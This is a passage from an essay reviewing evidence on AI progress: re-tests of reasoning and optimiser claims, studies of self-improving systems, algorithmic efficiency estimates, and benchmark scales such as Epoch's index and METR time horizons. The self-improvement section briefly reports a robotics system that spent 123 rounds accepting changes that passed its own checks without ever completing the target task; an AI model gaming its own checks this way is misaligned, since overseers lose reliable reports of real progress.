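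They then re-tested published models on identical software, with ten seeds for the smaller tests and the best settings for each model. Other developers had built many of these models by adding reinforcement learning to R1-Distill, a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1-Distill averaged 28.7 percent on AIME 2024 and 22.3 percent on AIME 2025. The table gives the gains of four models built on it, with 95 percent intervals calculated from the averages and standard deviations that Hochlehnert and colleagues published.

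| Model | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) | Gain on AIME 2025 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS2 | 2.6 (−3.0 to 8.2) | 0.4 (−4.3 to 5.1) |
| STILL-3 | 6.0 (1.5 to 10.5) | 1.7 (−3.4 to 6.8) |
| FastCuRL | 7.6 (3.6 to 11.6) | 4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 (3.2 to 13.4) | 8.0 (3.8 to 12.2) |

The strong gains reported for the Open-RS models disappeared on re-testing, while DeepScaleR's gain held up on both tests. For the two models in between, STILL-3 and FastCuRL, the intervals in the table are more favorable than the conclusions of Hochlehnert and colleagues. They concluded that STILL-3 had not improved significantly and that FastCuRL's gain did not carry over significantly to the 2025 test. Their main chart compares each model's average with the spread of R1-Distill's individual runs. That comparison is too strict, because an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a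 single run. But the intervals in the table account only for variation between random seeds, and would be wider if they also accounted for the choice of questions.

Some gains on the older test did not carry over to the newer one. Reinforcement learning raised the score of LIMR, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 20.7 to 30.7 percent on AIME 2024, but its score on AIME 2025 went from 8.7 to 7.8 percent.

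Other gains were large and held up when retested. OpenThinker, which its developers trained on worked solutions from a stronger model, scored 30.5 percent on AIME 2024, up from 12.3 for the model it was built from, and 26.0 on AIME 2025, up from 7.3. Reinforcement learning also helped models that had not already been through this sort of training. The study is therefore good evidence that many groups overstated the gains from small additions to small models. It provides little evidence about reinforcement learning at the largest companies, which train far bigger models on far more practice material.

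### Faster training that mostly came from tuning

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. AdamW has been the standard choice for language models for years, although many papers claim that replacements train 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Pretraining can account for most of the cost of a model, so an optimiser that really doubled training speed would save a lot of money.

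Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives. For each optimiser, they changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the prediction loss, and repeated this until no change helped. They did this for several model sizes and amounts of data. For their largest model, with 1.2 billion parameters, a full search for every optimiser would have taken too much compute, so they predicted the best settings from the results for smaller models. A full search for AdamW at that size confirmed that the prediction was close.

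To measure speed, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss L after training on D tokens:

L(D) = αD^(−B) + β

The curve gives the number of tokens AdamW would need to match another optimiser's final loss. If the new optimiser reaches that loss in 10 billion tokens and AdamW needs 13 billion, the speedup is 1.3.

Wen and colleagues found that no optimiser they tested was more than about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. Much of the advantage claimed in earlier papers came from comparing against a poorly tuned AdamW. Several of those papers had taken AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe, and Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe could make a small model train twice as fast. The paper that introduced Soap, one of the better alternatives, had tuned its AdamW baseline separately, and its claimed speedup of 1.4 times was among the closest to what Wen and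 colleagues measured.

The remaining advantage also shrank as models grew. Muon, another of the better alternatives, was about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on small models but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size it did no better on ordinary benchmarks, averaging 66.98 percent to AdamW's 67.15. A fitted curve suggested that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

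That last result is an extrapolation, and the developers of Kimi K2, a much larger model, chose a variant of Muon, which is some evidence against it. Careful re-tests can also disagree. Semenov and colleagues ranked an optimiser called Mars above Muon, while Wen and colleagues, working at about the same time, ranked Muon higher. Wen and colleagues think this is largely because Semenov's group trained on smaller batches of data. Both groups still found that some alternatives beat AdamW, so the gains were real, but a saving of a tenth is a much smaller step than a doubling.

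### Systems that claim to improve themselves

Amodei's argument that AI progress has sped up depends on AI systems helping to build their successors, which is often called recursive self-improvement. Chen and colleagues searched for academic papers on this idea in October 2026 and found 173, of which 106 had appeared since the start of September. They examined how the researchers tested their claims in the 90 studies that ran such a system and described it as recursive self-improvement.

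Most of the self-improvement studies tested the final system on something beyond the tasks used to develop it, but only 60 percent used tasks that played no part in choosing which version to report. Only 22 percent ran the whole process at least twice and checked the results independently. These figures are probably too high. A language model classified many of the papers, and when a human independently classified a random sample, a third reader sided with the human in 174 of 177 disagreements. Among the self-improvement studies in that sample, the shares were 45 and 14 percent.

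The claim that matters most for acceleration is that a system has become better at making improvements. A rising score can't establish this, because the system being improved changes along with the improver, and some systems are easier to improve than others. The clean test applies the old improver to one copy of a system and the new improver to an identical copy, with the same budget for each. Only four of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver did this. In one of them, MetaRSI, the new improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9.

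Gains that were not tested on new tasks may still be real, and some of the studies did run such tests. One coding system, the Mendel Gödel Machine, improved from 50.8 to 93.2 percent on the tasks used for its development. It also gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other coding benchmarks, so the improvement was real but much smaller than on the development tasks. By contrast, a robotics system spent 123 rounds accepting changes that passed its own checks without ever completing the target task.

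### The rebuilt ImageNet test

The best evidence on the other side comes from image recognition. By 2019 researchers had been competing on the same few test sets for nearly ten years, and many had tuned their models on those images. One could reasonably suspect that the models had learned little beyond the quirks of the tests.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether published gains carry over to new images. They built new test sets for ImageNet and a smaller benchmark, CIFAR-10, by taking new images from the original sources and having people label them under the original instructions. They then tested models from a decade of research. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model dropped from 83 to 72 percent, which Recht and colleagues equate to losing about five years of progress.

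There were three possible causes: chance, harder images, or models that had adapted to the old test. Chance could explain only a point or so with 10,000 new images. If the models had adapted to the old test, the later ones should have lost the most, because researchers had tuned them against it for longest. In fact they usually lost slightly less. On ImageNet the results lay close to a straight line:

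new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each extra point on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.7. AlexNet, one of the early neural networks in the comparison, scored 56.5 percent on the old ImageNet test and 44.0 on the new one. The best recent model scored 82.9 and 72.2. The progress was real, since the newer model led AlexNet by 26.4 points on the old images and 28.2 on the new ones.

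Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder, since they could almost recover the original scores by keeping only the easiest ones. This means the models were fragile, and a score of 83 percent partly reflected how someone had selected the pictures. The ranking barely changed, but a few models with nearly equal scores swapped places, so the result supports the long trend more strongly than it supports any single small step. The study covers only new images of the same kind, and doesn't address flawed questions or test material that has leaked into training data.

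### Why a subfield can stall while the field advances

Researchers in a subfield compete to improve one component, while others improve the components they all share. On a standard set of bird photographs, replacing GoogleNet with BN-Inception, a later network, raised accuracy from 41.1 to 51.1 percent before any metric learning. A metric learning paper that made this replacement could report ten points of progress even if its own idea added nothing. Users of the system would still benefit, but the credit would belong to the network's designers. Similarly, Blalock and colleagues found that pruning improved a given network, but switching to a better network usually helped more.

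Re-testing often changes the explanation for a gain without removing the gain. A developer who doubles training speed by correcting the learning rate saves as much money as one who does it with a new optimiser. But a developer can make that correction only once, whereas any number of papers can report the same doubling by comparing a new optimiser with the same badly tuned baseline. Wen and colleagues list ten optimisers claimed to be faster than AdamW, eight of them by a factor of two. Adding up published gains would count much of this improvement repeatedly.

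Developers can also keep only the few published ideas that work on their own models. The improvements from these ideas will usually be smaller than the papers claimed, which fits with incremental progress.

Comparing models released several years apart is a safer way to measure progress than adding up the improvements claimed in between. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, the best model scored 28 points higher than AlexNet, and each score had a margin of error of about one point. Such a comparison can show that the field advanced, but not how much of the gain came from better methods rather than more data and computing power.

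## Dividing the gains among ideas, computing power and data

Researchers compare the gains from better methods and from more computing power using the same unit, training compute. They fix a level of performance, such as a prediction loss or a benchmark score, and find how much compute the old and new methods each need to reach it. If the old method needs 6 × 10²³ FLOP and the new one needs 2 × 10²³, the new method is three times as efficient. This ratio is the standard measure of algorithmic progress. The name is slightly misleading because the measure includes anything that reduces the compute needed, such as better training data.

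Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. Suppose a developer uses five times as much compute as last year and has methods that are three times as efficient. Effective compute has then grown 15-fold, so the new model should perform like one trained with last year's methods on 15 times last year's compute. Because the two factors multiply, the natural way to split the credit is on a logarithmic scale:

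compute's share = ln 5 / ln 15 = 1.61 / 2.71 = 59%

If methods improve sixfold a year instead, effective compute grows 30-fold and compute's share falls to 47 percent. The efficiency estimate therefore determines whether computing power or better methods contributed more, and published estimates differ by far more than a factor of two.

### How fast methods improve

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, collected the main estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The best known, by Ho and colleagues (2024), covers pretraining in hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. Three later estimates also include some gains from training after pretraining: one by Ho and colleagues (2025), one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), and one by Aaron Scher in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

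| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | 6× | 2× to 50× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), alternative regression | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
| Scher, overall judgement | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Epoch AI, the essay's own guess | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

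The intervals are so wide partly because companies rarely publish their training compute, and partly because both ways of using the data are fragile. For each score on the Artificial Analysis index, Scher plotted a line showing the least training compute any model had needed to reach it by each date. The median line fell 16-fold a year and a weighted average gave nearly 60-fold, but individual lines ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. One line began with Grok 3, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with much less compute. Scher admits that nobody had made discoveries that large in a week.

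Ho and colleagues (2025) used a statistical model instead:

capability = k × log₁₀(compute) + b

Let k be the number of points a model gains from ten times more compute, and b the quality of its methods and data. The annual efficiency gain is 10 raised to the power of (yearly rise in b) / k. If b rises by 8 points a year, the gain is 6.3-fold when k is 10 and 40-fold when k is 5. Halving k squares the gain, and Ho and colleagues had to estimate k from 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama. Whitfill also objected that the 2024 study treated all laboratories as having equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's essay, whose author worked on that study, concedes that true growth could therefore be up to nine times slower than estimated.

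Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher estimated catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing level of ability falls. This is different from the improvement that better methods bring to the best models. Catch-up can be faster because a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of a larger model, BERT, with 3 percent of its training compute. That 3 percent excludes the compute used to train BERT, without which nobody could have made DistilBERT.

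Amodei guessed in 2025 that methods were improving about fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) disputes this rate because it would compound to 16,000-fold over seven years, and suggests that the estimate may involve double counting. For example, suppose a company buys more chips, but connecting them all reduces the time each one is busy from 60 percent to 40 percent. If its engineers bring the figure back to 60 percent, the company might record a 1.5-fold gain in methods and also count the new chips at full value, even though it has only restored its earlier efficiency.

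Forecasters still have to choose a number. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent progress came from compute and half from software. If compute grew fivefold a year, this implies that software also improved fivefold a year, which is well inside every interval in the table except the alternative regression's.

### Taking a language model apart

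None of these estimates identifies the ideas responsible. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues put the total gain at about 22,000-fold over roughly a decade. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for that gain by experiment. They built a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced its modern parts with older ones, one at a time. They then measured how much compute each version needed to reduce its prediction loss to 5.3, a very modest target equivalent to choosing among 200 equally likely tokens.

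| Part | Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | Applying it before each block instead of after | 1.87× |
| Optimiser | SGD to AdamW | 1.67× |
| Position encoding, which gives the model the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44× |
| Activation function, a simple non-linear step inside each layer | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17× |
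| Learning-rate schedule, which changes the size of the updates during training | Several common schedules | under 1.05× |

These gains also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues made a "retro" transformer with old versions of everything in the table except the optimiser. The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. An old part can work worse in a modern model than in an old one, which they compare to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The size of the overlap is uncertain, because 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many training runs, and comparing individual runs gives 2.7, much closer to 3.55.

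They then compared the modern transformer with the LSTM, which it largely replaced in language work after 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size, whereas a transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a loss of 5.3. They added other papers' estimates of the gains from better datasets, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts, which uses only part of the network for each token. This brought the total gain to about 76-fold, still 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain they were trying to explain.

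### An advantage that grows with scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gains by training LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. They fitted a curve to each type:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. At those values, halving the removable part of the loss takes about 31,000 times as much compute with an LSTM and about 1,700 times as much with a transformer, so the transformer's advantage grows about 18-fold with each halving. The study doesn't establish why, though a plausible reason is that the LSTM's fixed-size summary of earlier text loses more of what a larger network could have used.

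The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's, so the parts added since 2017 helped by about the same factor at every size tested. Some other ideas help less as models grow. Wen and colleagues, for instance, found that the Muon optimiser's lead over AdamW shrank in larger models.

A second improvement, in how developers divide compute between model size and training text, also helps more at larger scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into bigger models. Under their formula, a developer with 100 times more compute should use about 29 times more parameters but only 3.5 times more text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained the Chinchilla model, found that the two should grow about equally, or roughly tenfold each in this case. The difference hardly matters for small models, but following the 2020 formula wastes a lot of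 compute on large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and got the following gains over an LSTM.

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360× | 100% |

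This is within a factor of 6.5 of the figure from Ho and colleagues. (An earlier version of the paper, which people still quote, gave a total above 20,000, but for larger training runs.) Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in methods has been punctuated, with rare changes of architecture interrupting long periods of small refinements. By their estimate, the transformer already improved efficiency 77-fold at the scale of 2017, equal to about four years of progress at a rate of threefold a year. The rest of its advantage appeared gradually as developers trained larger models, so measurements of efficiency over those years would have shown steady algorithmic progress even without new ideas.

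The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the efficiency gains of a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers over LSTMs and over ordinary transformers. The gain over LSTMs grew by 63 percent a year, while the gain over ordinary transformers stayed at twofold, so the measured rate of progress in that comparison was zero.

The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest experiments used around 10¹⁷ FLOP and the curves had to hold over another five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total of 3,360 would fall to about 500 or rise to about 36,000, though the transformer and the rebalancing would still account for most of it. Gundlach and colleagues based their LSTM on settings from Melis and colleagues, whose careful tuning had once put the LSTM ahead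 of newer architectures. But researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and almost no time on large LSTMs, so better tuning may explain some of the transformer's advantage. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts also increased with scale, to 7-fold in one and 20-fold in the other, which would give scale-dependent ideas an even larger role.

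### Comparing 809 released models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked how much of the difference between finished models comes from compute and how much from techniques that a company keeps to itself. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They estimated training compute from parameter and token counts and fitted this equation:

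ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + model

Here y is the score after a correction for guessing. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which accounts for scores flattening out near 0 and 100 percent. Ten times more compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50 to 69 percent. The period term measures what developers in general gained over time. The company term, or "secret sauce", is the advantage that one company's models have over others with the same compute and release period. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

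Any of these terms can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute. The period term rose by 0.69 between the first and last periods, so shared progress was worth 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5 times more compute. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so the rate was roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the older estimate of three. But this result warrants caution, because all of the gain appears by the middle period, and among the 122 models from major developers the gain shrinks to about 2.2-fold, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain.

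Mertens and colleagues then break down two changes by what contributed to them. The first is the rise in the top score from 30.2 percent, for Meta's Llama 2 70B, to 84.6 percent, for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The second is the change from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which has nearly the same low score but used much less computing power. The table gives the contributions in log-odds.

| Source | Best models | Cheap models |
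|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute accounts for more than all of the improvement, because GPT-4.5 did worse than the equation predicts for a model of its size. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. For the low-compute models, better methods made up for a 50-fold cut in compute. Techniques shared across the industry and those specific to one company contributed about equally.

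The companies also differed widely in how efficiently they used compute. Microsoft's models were about 60 times as efficient as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's were only 2.3 times as efficient. Even within one company, a model near the top of the range was 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom. Some of these differences may come from distillation or from training aimed at exam questions, so they aren't a pure measure of engineering skill.

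The frontier result depends on an uncertain figure for GPT-4.5's training compute. OpenAI has not published it, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly 5,000 times as much as Llama 2 70B. If that estimate were 20 times too high, compute's contribution would drop from 2.9 to 1.9. They repeated the analysis without such estimates, and compute was still the largest factor.

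The other number, 0.79, comes from all 809 models, most of them small. Among the 61 largest models from major developers, ten times more compute added only 0.47 points. At that rate, compute accounts for about 1.7 of the 2.5 points gained from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, or roughly two-thirds. Compute still contributes the most, but better methods contribute considerably more than the headline figure suggests.

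### Methods and scale share the credit

These percentages are based on the assumption that the gains from compute and methods can be separated, which is false when a method's value depends on scale. Suppose a new method is equivalent to a 10-fold increase in compute at today's scale and a 100-fold increase when compute is 1,000 times greater, and a developer adopts it while also increasing compute 1,000-fold. Measured in the old method's compute, the total gain is 100,000-fold. The method accounts for a factor of 10, or 20 percent of the gain on a log scale, if we count the switch first, and a factor of 100, or 40 percent, if we count the extra compute first.

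Either order is valid. When Mertens and colleagues divided up the differences among all their models, they used Shapley decomposition, which averages over every possible order. This is a reasonable convention, but the average of 20 and 40 percent is no more objective than either figure.

### Better data

Studies of efficiency rarely measure data separately. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that data explains most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by combining public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. The oldest collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest drew on a far larger part of the web and was filtered by a program trained to predict which text improves a model.

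At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest data to the newest helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. If these gains multiplied, making both changes would be equivalent to using 44 times the compute. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. The benefits again overlap, although Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent because the gains in test scores roughly add up.

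The result is good evidence that data mattered more than recipes for small models on easy multiple-choice questions, but it may not hold for large models. Patel and Han suspect that a small model benefits more from careful selection because it has little capacity to waste. They also point out that many recipe changes helped mainly by keeping large training runs from breaking down, which a test on small models can't show.

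A replication of GPT-2 also suggests that several factors contributed to the gains. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and Andrej Karpathy's nanochat now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly divides this 600-fold saving into 8-fold from better data, 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods and 2.5-fold from software that makes fuller use of the chips. These are guesses chosen to fit the total, but they illustrate how little of a fall in cost may come from new learning methods.

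### Reasoning and compute spent on answers

Effective compute was designed for models that answer immediately. Reasoning models use extra compute each time they work through a question, which isn't included in their training compute. On the version of the index that Scher used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 with reasoning on and 41 with it off. An analysis of training compute alone would count the nine-point difference as a gain in efficiency.

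In another of Scher's examples, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, outperformed the older Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months, with about a tenth of the training compute. That is an efficiency gain of about 40-fold a year. But the newer model wrote so many more tokens per answer that it cost more to use. Scher thinks this matters little for judging dangerous abilities, because a single attempt is usually cheap. A business that makes millions of requests, however, may save nothing.

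Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that the move to reasoning models raised scores on some science and mathematics tests about as much as using ten times more pretraining compute would have. Nobody has published a curve of how this gain changes with scale. Forethought thinks the gain probably grows with scale, because reinforcement learning can only reward correct answers if the model sometimes produces them, and small models often don't. The gain is hard to measure because companies seldom disclose how much compute they use after pretraining. In November 2026, James Tillman of Forethought wrote that some models now keep improving when given far more compute per task than they ever used in training.

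### Whether progress is "only scaling"

People who say that AI progress is only scaling may mean that the best models improved mainly because developers used more compute. The evidence supports this for conventional language models between 2022 and early 2025, though about two-thirds is as defensible an estimate of compute's share of the improvement as 80 to 90 percent. But the evidence comes mostly from one group, as the ablation study and the study of 809 models share a senior author, Neil Thompson of MIT. Nobody outside the companies has run comparable experiments at frontier scale.

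The claim is almost certainly false if it is taken to mean that developers could have reached the same point without new ideas. Nearly all of the 809 models are transformers, so the regression mostly compares models that already share the most valuable idea. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that a developer using an LSTM and the other methods of 2012 would have needed over 3,000 times as much compute to match a notable model of 2023. More compute would not have produced the same progress without the transformer, though the transformer would also have been much less valuable without the added compute.

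The claim has become weaker since early 2025, even in its first sense. Epoch AI's essay describes a year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, and suggests that better data is the likelier explanation. Mertens and colleagues left ten reasoning models out of their main analysis because they couldn't count the compute those models used to produce answers. When they included the ten models, frontier progress depended less on scale, although scale was still the largest factor.

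If most of the gains came from compute, steady spending would explain why progress looked incremental, and a slowdown in spending should slow progress too. Both MIT studies draw this conclusion. Dependence on compute would also limit how far AI systems could speed up their own development by finding better methods on a fixed supply of chips. Epoch AI's essay considers runaway self-improvement less likely for this reason but doesn't rule it out, partly because automated researchers might be good at improving data.

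The history of the transformer suggests that if current methods still lack an ingredient, as LeCun and Sutskever believe, it could be hard to recognise. At the smallest scale Gundlach and colleagues compared, the transformer was only about eight times as efficient as the LSTM. Another idea whose advantage grows with scale might do no better than existing methods in small tests. A university group with a few chips could test it, find nothing worth publishing and abandon it.

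## Putting many tests on one scale and measuring the pace

Mertens and colleagues could compare all their models on one exam, but by the end of their study the top score was 85 percent. With only 15 points left, the exam will be of little use for the next few years. A benchmark is called saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Researchers then write a harder one, but a score of 20 percent on the new benchmark has no obvious relation to 85 percent on the old one.

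Old trends are also a poor guide to which abilities will improve next. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of someone who studied speech recognition scores in 2013. That person might have predicted the 2015 scores, but could not have known that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

A test reveals little about which of two models is better if it is far too hard or far too easy for both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. Similarly, o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

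Measuring a long trend requires a scale that outlasts any single test. Epoch AI builds one from the pattern of scores across many tests. Another approach is to rate every task by how long a person takes to do it.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins old and new tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model, estimated from results on many benchmarks. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues on a different numerical scale. They assume that each score follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

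score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. When the tasks are all about equally hard, α is high and scores go from nearly zero to nearly perfect over a small range of capability. Mixing easy and hard tasks lowers α, so scores climb more slowly.

The formula also shows why real improvements are hard to distinguish from noise when a test is nearly saturated. A small gain in capability raises the score by α × score × (1 − score) per unit of capability, so the same gain raises a score of 97 percent only about one-ninth as much as a score of 50 percent.

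Two benchmarks can share a scale if some models have taken both. In this made-up example, both benchmarks have a slope of 2 and the old one has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Old test | New test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | not taken | 0.20 |
| B | 95% | 12% | 1.47 |
| C | not taken | 50% | 2.47 |

Model B scored 95 percent on the old test, so its capability is ln(0.95 / 0.05) / 2, or 1.47. It scored only 12 percent on the new test, so that test's difficulty is 1.00 above B's capability, or 2.47. Model C scored 50 percent on the new test, so its capability equals the test's difficulty, 2.47. C is therefore 2.27 units ahead of A, although they never took the same test.

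The weak point of this method is the link between the two tests, which depends on B's score. If B had scored 97 percent on the old test instead of 95, its capability would be 1.74, and the new test and model C would both move up by 0.27. A two-point difference in one score would therefore shift the results by about half a year of progress at the pace Ho and colleagues measured. The example also assumes the slopes are known. In practice the researchers must estimate them too, so they need many models that have each taken several tests.

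The dataset contains 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. It excludes models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. A computer then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the scores together. The search used no release dates or training compute figures, so the method does not force capability to rise over time.

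The data don't determine the scale's zero point or unit size, so Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. The curve predicts that this gap would raise a WinoGrande score from 83 to 93 percent. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 5, the same gap would raise the score from 8 to 94 percent. This could help explain why GPT-5.2 gained so much on ARC-AGI-2 and so little on the Artificial Analysis index.

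### What the index shows about pace

Ho and colleagues found that the best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 0.67. That is roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The points lie close to a straight line, but this doesn't settle whether progress is linear or exponential, because the answer depends on the scale. Ho and colleagues also matched their scores to estimates of how long a task, in human working time, each model could complete half the time:

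task length in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

By this formula, GPT-4 could handle tasks of about four minutes and GPT-5 tasks of about three hours. A steady gain of 0.55 units a year doubles the task length about every four months. So the same progress can be a straight line on the index and the "exponential" that Amodei describes.

The line also bends. The list of example models that Ho and colleagues published includes these, to which the table adds release dates.

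| Model | Released | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.81 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 |

From GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, the best score on the list rose by 0.07 in a year. Over the next 17 months it rose by 0.98, or 0.69 a year. On these figures the pace picked up in 2024, the year OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. The timing suggests that reasoning contributed, and even o1-mini scored higher than GPT-4.5, a far larger model without reasoning.

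The size of the change is less certain. The list contains only examples, so some other model may have led in late 2023. GPT-4 was also unusually far ahead when it came out. Claude 2.0, released four months later, scored only 1.40. A trend that begins with an outlier starts out flat while other models catch up, which makes the later growth look like a bigger change than it was.

A single number per model also hides differences in what models are good at. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, while Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark about images of places. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. The method still predicts most scores fairly well, explaining about 81 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But many scores came from outside sources, which often used different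 harnesses (the software that feeds a model its tasks and collects its answers) for different models. Ho and colleagues also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any models had done well on them yet.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The task lengths in that formula come from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an ongoing set of measurements by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works. When AI agents complete a task, they usually finish several times faster than people do.

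METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them as they do each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. For times of one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is 2.5 hours and the ordinary average is 3.7. The tasks range from software decisions that take a few seconds to projects that take more than eight hours, and a program can score nearly all of them automatically.

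METR then gives the model six attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 percent horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is two hours and β is 1. The model then succeeds on 80 percent of half-hour tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its 50 percent horizon is two hours and its 80 percent horizon is 30 minutes.

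Most employers would want a success rate far above 80 percent. On the same curve, the 99 percent horizon is a little over one minute. METR doesn't report this figure, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. METR finds that the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates, and expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend.

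A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to average 50% success across two-hour tasks, though people often take this to mean that it succeeds half the time on any one of them. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about two and a quarter hours at the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. The time a task takes people is clearly not the only thing that makes it hard for a model.

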